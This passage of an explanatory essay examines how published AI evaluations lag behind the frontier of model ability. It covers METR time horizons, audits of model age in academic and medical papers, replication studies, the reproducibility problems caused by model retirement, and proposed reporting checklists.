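It also helps explain the 2025 trial. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the models the programmers used most, had a horizon of about an hour. The programmers' tasks took them about two hours, but they knew their projects extremely well. If outsiders would have needed 5 to 18 times as long, METR would have classed these as tasks of 10 to 36 hours, far longer than the model could usually complete.

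In November 2026 Naam compared METR's chart with records of AI use inside two companies. He calculated that AI succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates based on METR's data were 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. Naam accepts that an expert's greater speed could explain up to a tenfold difference, but he attributes the rest to the messiness of real work and says the gap is growing.

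In OpenAI's own figures, the pace of progress appears to depend on the success rate required. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, agents completed 23% of tasks of that length without human help in March and 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. Fitting METR's curve to the two figures for each month gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October, a doubling about every five months. The same curves give an 80% horizon of about 13 minutes in March and 16 in October, so by that standard there was little progress.

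The 80% horizons are especially rough because each curve is based on only two figures. OpenAI's researchers may also have given the agents harder tasks as the agents improved, in which case both horizons grew faster than estimated here.

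## Published studies that test superseded models

METR could say within months that its measurements had gone out of date, but most research on AI reaches readers more slowly. While researchers test a model, write up the results and wait for reviewers, AI companies release new models. The evaluation lag is the time between a model's release and the publication of a study that tests it. In 2026 several groups of researchers measured how far behind published studies are.

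### How far the tested models trail the frontier

For *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) searched an index of academic papers for work on language models published between January 2022 and April 2026. Of 112,303 candidates, 18,574 tested a named model on a practical task in fields such as medicine, law, education and programming. An AI model read the abstracts, and two people labelled a sample to check its work.

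The comparison of tested models uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which GPT-5 scores 150. A paper's gap is the score of the best model available at the time of testing minus the score of the best model it tested. For example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores 142.0 and Claude Opus 4.5 scores 149.9, so a paper that tested only Claude 3.7 Sonnet when Claude Opus 4.5 was the best available would have a gap of 7.9 points.

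Among the 12,668 papers for which Gringras and Salahshoor could calculate the gap, the median was 10.45 points. The gap was zero in the 17% of papers whose authors had tested the best model available. Overall, the gap grew by 4.07 points a year. The frontier rose by about 12.5 points a year over the same period, so the models in published studies improved about two thirds as fast. In the first quarter of 2026, the best model in a paper was most often GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released in May 2024.

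The median depends heavily on a guess about when the tests took place. Only 18.4% of the papers whose full text was available reported this. For the rest, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed that testing took place 180 days before publication, though they also tried other assumptions.

| Assumed time from test to publication | Median gap (index points) |
|---|---|
| 0 days | 14.84 |
| 180 days | 10.45 |
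| 365 days | 3.83 |

The gap to the frontier is smaller when the test date is earlier, because the frontier was lower then. Among the 746 papers that stated a test date and tested a model with an index score, the median gap was 3.52 points. At the frontier's average pace, 10.45 points is about ten months of progress, and 3.52 points is a little over three months.

Researchers who record their test dates may also take more trouble to use a new model, which would make those 746 papers better than average. Or most papers may take closer to a year than six months to appear, in which case the true median for all papers is about 4 points. The audit can't settle this. But the first row of the table involves hardly any guesswork, because it shows the gap on the day of publication, the earliest anyone can read the paper. Even if researchers tested a nearly new model, it was usually behind the frontier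 by a year's progress or more when readers saw the result.

A few popular models have a large influence on these figures. Many papers identify the model they tested only as "ChatGPT", which the audit counts as GPT-3.5 Turbo, an early version. Assigning the version by date instead lowers the median gap to 9.01. Gringras and Salahshoor also examined papers that tested a weaker model although the same company had released a stronger one within 90 days of it. The median difference between the two models was 12.63 points. However, almost two thirds of these papers involved GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, whose listed dates are exactly 90 days apart. Moving GPT-4's date by one day lowers the median to 8.54.

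### Conclusions about "AI" in general

Testing an old model does little harm if readers know which model it was. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of abstracts instead draw a conclusion about AI or language models as a class. They had to correct for errors by the AI model that read the abstracts. It flagged about 42% of them as making such a claim. Judging by the human labels, it caught about 76% of the abstracts that did so and wrongly flagged about 5% of the others. If the true share is $x$, then

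$$0.76x + 0.05(1 - x) = 0.42,$$

which gives $x \approx 0.52$. Their fuller calculation puts the share between 47% and 58%. It seems to be growing, since the human labels show such claims in 42% of the papers from 2022 to 2024 and 60% of those from 2025 and 2026.

Gringras and Salahshoor imagine researchers who test GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap model, without letting it reason at length, use tools or search the web. The researchers write in their abstract that language models fail at clinical diagnosis, and a newspaper reports that AI fails at it. A doctor who reads either account cannot tell that the result concerns a minor model with most of its abilities switched off.

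Settings are even harder to find out than model names. Among papers that tested a model with an optional reasoning mode, 21.2% of full texts and 2.2% of abstracts said whether it was on. Small handicaps can compound. If each of nine poor settings cuts a model's performance by 10%, the model keeps only $0.9^9$, or 39%, of its original performance. In a worked illustration, Gringras and Salahshoor reduce a score of 80.8% on SWE-bench Verified to 9.9% in nine steps. The illustration is weak evidence, because six of the steps are estimates taken from other comparisons and the three measured steps also replace the model with an older one.

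The audit found no evidence that papers reporting failure tested worse models than papers reporting success. Papers with negative conclusions tested models 0.29 points closer to the frontier than papers with positive ones, a difference that could easily be chance. Old models are therefore as much a problem for favourable studies as for critical ones.

### Evaluation lag in medicine

Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026), in *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, measured the lag in time rather than index points. They collected 11,628 records from PubMed, the main database of medical research, of which 5,775 named a model with a known release date. The mean time from the release of the newest model named to publication rose from 1.33 quarters (four months) in early 2023 to 6.08 quarters (eighteen months) in the second quarter of 2026.

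Some increase in the mean lag was to be expected, because once a company stops updating a family of models, studies of that family fall one quarter further behind every quarter. If medical researchers had kept to the mix of families they used in 2023, the mean lag would have reached 10.92 quarters. The actual lag grew by 0.329 quarters per quarter instead of 0.753, so their moves to newer models offset 56% of the drift ($1 - 0.329/0.753$).

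Randomised trials, which doctors trust most, tested some of the oldest models. The median age of the model tested was seven quarters (21 months) in these trials and one quarter in preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review. The sample of trials was small, since only 84 of the 11,628 records were randomised trials and 58 of those named a model.

Bin Tareaf and colleagues argue that trials are further behind because of the models they test, not because trials take a long time. They found that 62% of the trials had tested a family that its maker no longer updated, compared with 16% of preprints. Among studies of families still receiving updates, trials were no further behind than other designs. Suppose every study of a discontinued family is eight quarters behind and every study of a current one is one quarter behind. The median trial would then be eight quarters behind and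 the median preprint one, even though trials and preprints on the same family have the same lag.

The arithmetic in this account is right, but it doesn't show that slowness is harmless. The measure treats each study as having tested the newest version of its model family available on publication day. A trial that tested the original GPT-4 of March 2023 and took two years to appear therefore counts as having tested a later version of GPT-4. Slow trials of current families look up to date however long they took. A trial that began in 2023 with GPT-3.5, then a reasonable choice, and appeared in 2025 counts as a study of a discontinued family because the research was slow. Bin Tareaf and colleagues acknowledge that only 22 trials named a family still being updated, too few to rule out an effect of research time.

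They suggest designing trials so that researchers can replace the model partway through. This would help whichever explanation is correct, but it would also complicate the result, because the trial would measure an average of the two models unless it was large enough to report them separately.

### What an 18-month lag amounts to

METR's time horizons give one way to express a lag as a difference in ability. If the horizon doubles every $D$ months, it grows by a factor of $2^{L/D}$ over a lag of $L$ months. The table uses doubling times of four months, which fits recent models, and seven months, which fits the longer record.

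| Lag | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months (all medical studies, early 2023) | 2 | 1.5 |
| 18 months (all medical studies, mid-2026) | 23 | 6 |
| 21 months (median randomised trial) | 38 | 8 |

When a typical medical study appears in 2026, the best available models might complete software tasks 6 to 23 times as long as those the best models could complete 18 months earlier.

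A model with 6 or 23 times the time horizon isn't necessarily 6 or 23 times as accurate, even on software tasks. On METR's curve, a model with horizon $h$ has odds of $(h/t)^{\beta}$ of completing a task of length $t$. For the same task, a 23-fold increase in the horizon multiplies the odds by $23^{\beta}$, which is about 6 with the $\beta$ of 0.58 that fits Claude Opus 4.5. A sixfold increase multiplies them by about 2.8.

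| Older model's chance of success | With a horizon 6 times as long | With a horizon 23 times as long |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 13% | 24% |
| 50% | 74% | 86% |
| 90% | 96% | 98% |

Even this conversion has no basis for a clinical task, because METR's curve comes mostly from software tasks and a diagnosis doesn't become harder in proportion to the time a doctor spends on it. Medical scores also have limits that no model can exceed. If the patient's notes leave out the decisive fact in one case out of ten, a model that reads the notes perfectly will get no more than about 90% right, apart from lucky guesses. An old model may already have been close to that limit, or far below it for a reason that its successor shares.

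Iacono (2026) writes in *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence*, "Age is not an effect size." He cites OpenAI's own comparison of GPT-5.6 with GPT-5.5, which had come out less than three months earlier. The newer model scored 11 points higher on a test of medical work, 15.1 higher on one of computer use and 5.8 higher on one of longer tasks. Because the gains differed this much for the same difference in age, a reader can't discount every old result by a standard amount.

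### Claims that age quickly and claims that don't

Iacono, of Charles Sturt University in Australia, distinguishes a model's age from what he calls claim currency, which is how far a conclusion still holds after the models and products around it have changed. One paper can contain some claims that expire within months and others that last for years. He proposes the following guide.

| Type of claim | Examples | How fast it ages |
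|---|---|---|
| Current ability or ranking | Accuracy, leaderboard position, "AI can't do this" | Fast, after a major new model or a change of harness |
| Behaviour of a product | Refusals, speed, cost, use of tools | Fast, when the product or its rules change |
| Patterns of error | Types of mistake, effects of prompts | It varies, and a pattern may outlast the score |
| Effects on people and institutions | Trust, learning, adoption, ways of working | Often slowly, though the model still matters |

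Iacono calls this a proposal, and nobody has yet checked whether claims go out of date in this order. METR's 2025 trial of programmers fits it reasonably well. The finding that AI slowed them down was about AI's ability at the time, and a year later METR no longer thought it held for newer tools. The finding that they misjudged AI's effect was about people and may last longer, although it too could change as programmers gain experience.

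Iacono also examined 40 studies that appeared between July 2025 and July 2026. The newest model in each study had a median age of 281 days overall, 395 days for journal articles and 56 days for preprints. Some preprints still tested old models, including three posted on the same day in July 2026 whose models were 455 to 722 days old. Iacono chose the studies for variety and coded them alone, so the figures describe only those 40 papers.

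A randomised trial published in 2026 gives the date of the AI assistance it tested in its title, "Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology". The researchers asked 153 people with little laboratory experience to carry out biology tasks, some with the help of AI models and others with only ordinary internet resources. About 5% of the AI group and 7% of the internet-only group completed the main sequence of tasks, so AI gave no clear advantage. However, so few people finished in either group that the trial could have missed a moderate benefit.

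The title limits the result to the models of mid-2025. A reader in late 2026 can still use it as evidence about those models, and as a sign that a model's high scores on written biology tests don't automatically make the beginners who use it competent at the bench. Part of the difficulty of bench work is manual, and a better model doesn't give beginners steadier hands. But the trial can't show how much the models of late 2026 would help, so the headline "AI doesn't help novices in the laboratory" would overstate the result.

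### What happens when researchers repeat a study

Gringras and Salahshoor themselves state the main objection to all these audits: "Distance from the frontier is not distance from truth." They did not repeat any of the tests with newer models, so they don't know how many of the 18,574 papers would reach a different conclusion. The frontier may also be the wrong comparison. A hospital that can afford only a cheap model learns more from a study of that model than from a study of the best one. Gringras and Salahshoor had planned a second comparison limited to affordable models but dropped it because they had no record of past prices.

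Repeating the tests would answer the objection, but few researchers do it. Researchers clearly reran some of their tests with a successor model in only three of Iacono's 40 studies.

The available replications have had mixed results. An October 2025 study found that AI agents did better, by 18.4 percentage points, when they could ask for tools in ordinary language instead of a fixed format. *The Remarkable Effectiveness of Providing AI Agents with Natural Language Tools* (2026) repeated the test on 14 models and presents the result as confirmed. This is only weak evidence that the finding lasts, because some of the models the paper describes as new, including GPT-5, were already public in October 2025.

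Newer models are not always better at a given task. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) tested successive versions of several models as judges of whether a document is relevant to a search. On one collection of searches, Google's Gemini Flash matched the reference rating exactly 42.7% of the time in version 2.5 and 48.3% in version 3.6, but did worse in versions 3.7 and 3.8. Some other model families improved fairly steadily, while others went up and down. It would often have been wrong to dismiss an older study of this task because its models were out of date.

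In other cases, including METR's repeat of its own trial, the newer model changed the answer. The answer also changed on SWE-bench Verified, where Iacono reports that GPT-4o scored 33.2% and GPT-5 scored 74.9%, though OpenAI tested them under different conditions. An abstract based on GPT-4o could have correctly said that AI fails most of the benchmark's repairs, but that would be false of GPT-5.

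These cases are too few and too different from one another to show what share of published conclusions would still hold for newer models. They loosely fit Iacono's table, since the clearest reversals concern levels of ability. But judging relevance is also an ability, and the older results on it held up fairly well.

A full repeat after every new release would cost too much, so Iacono suggests that researchers choose a small set of cases in advance, including difficult cases and important failures, and test only those on the new model. A set made up only of past failures would exaggerate improvement. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly and fails 40 of them on the first attempt. If researchers give only those 40 to a second model that is no better, it will get about 24 right and appear to be much better. The set should therefore include questions that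 the old model answered correctly, and ideally the researchers should run the old model again.

### Models that nobody can test again

Researchers often can't repeat a study on the model it tested, because the company has withdrawn that model. In *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*, Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026) counted 8,931 mentions of the 50 most-mentioned models in 5,242 biomedical papers. In 42% of cases, the company had retired the model, or planned to, no later than two years after the paper appeared. Anthropic retired Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2025, sixteen months after releasing it, and a third of the 172 papers that used it came out after its retirement.

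GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo account for about four in ten of the mentions, and OpenAI scheduled both for retirement on 23 October 2026. Wolfrath and colleagues also left out papers that gave only a product name, such as "ChatGPT" or "Claude". Nobody could repeat those studies exactly, even while the product was on sale.

Researchers repeating studies have already had to deal with companies retiring models. *Revisiting Feedback-Driven LLM Code Repair* (2026) describes finishing all the runs on one Claude model before Anthropic's cut-off date. *When LLM Architectures Meet Smart Contract Vulnerability Detection* (2026) repeats a study that used three GPT models, all of which OpenAI planned to shut down that year. It also tests other companies' models to see whether the findings depended on GPT-4.

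Many studies use one AI model to grade another's answers, and either model can be withdrawn. *CARE-MH* (2026) re-examined three tests of mental health chatbots and found that one could not be fully reproduced because the companies had withdrawn the models that did the grading. Newer GPT and Gemini models gave the same answers lower marks than their predecessors had. A chatbot graded by the newer models could therefore score lower than an older one graded by their predecessors, even if it gave better advice.

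Wolfrath and colleagues recommend open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and keep, for work that has to remain repeatable. These made up only 12% of the mentions. The strongest models are usually not open, so a study that is easy to repeat may start further from the frontier. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering* (2025) suggests testing an open model alongside the commercial one as a compromise.

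Retiring a model makes results about it impossible to check, but it doesn't make them wrong, and results also fail for reasons unrelated to age. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) re-examines an earlier study by the same researchers of how AI models describe the structure of a prompt. Four of the eight models in the study's main table were no longer available. Only one of the seven claims and assumptions they checked still had strong support, and the researchers found all the failures by re-examining data they already had.

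### What reporting checklists can fix

Gringras and Salahshoor propose VERSIO-AI, a 13-item checklist that covers the exact model version, the dates of testing, the reasoning mode, the tools, the prompts and whether the conclusion matches the evidence. They want journals to reject papers that lack three core items, which they say would take about two sentences in total to supply. Iacono adds that authors should list any important new models when a journal accepts their paper, and should write "snapshot X, run on date Y, achieved Z" instead of "LLMs achieve Z".

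Medicine already has several checklists of this kind. CONSORT-AI requires reports of clinical trials to state the version of the algorithm, and TRIPOD-LLM has 19 main items for studies of language models. Bin Tareaf and colleagues searched only the titles and abstracts of randomised trials, and found that half of those that named a model specified its version. They concluded that nobody can tell which system the others tested, which goes too far, because such details are usually in the methods section. Gringras and Salahshoor cite an audit of 159 papers in leading medical journals in which 96.9% gave the model version, but only 49.1% gave the exact prompt and 15.1% dealt with random variation in the answers.

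A checklist lets readers work out how old a study is. The test date matters most for this, but it is not among the three core items that Gringras and Salahshoor propose, which are the model version, the level of ability the paper claims to measure and the reasoning mode. Their separate specification does require the date, and they say they have not yet reconciled the two. Requiring it seems better, since their estimate of the median gap ranges from 3.83 to 14.84 points mainly because most authors left the date out.
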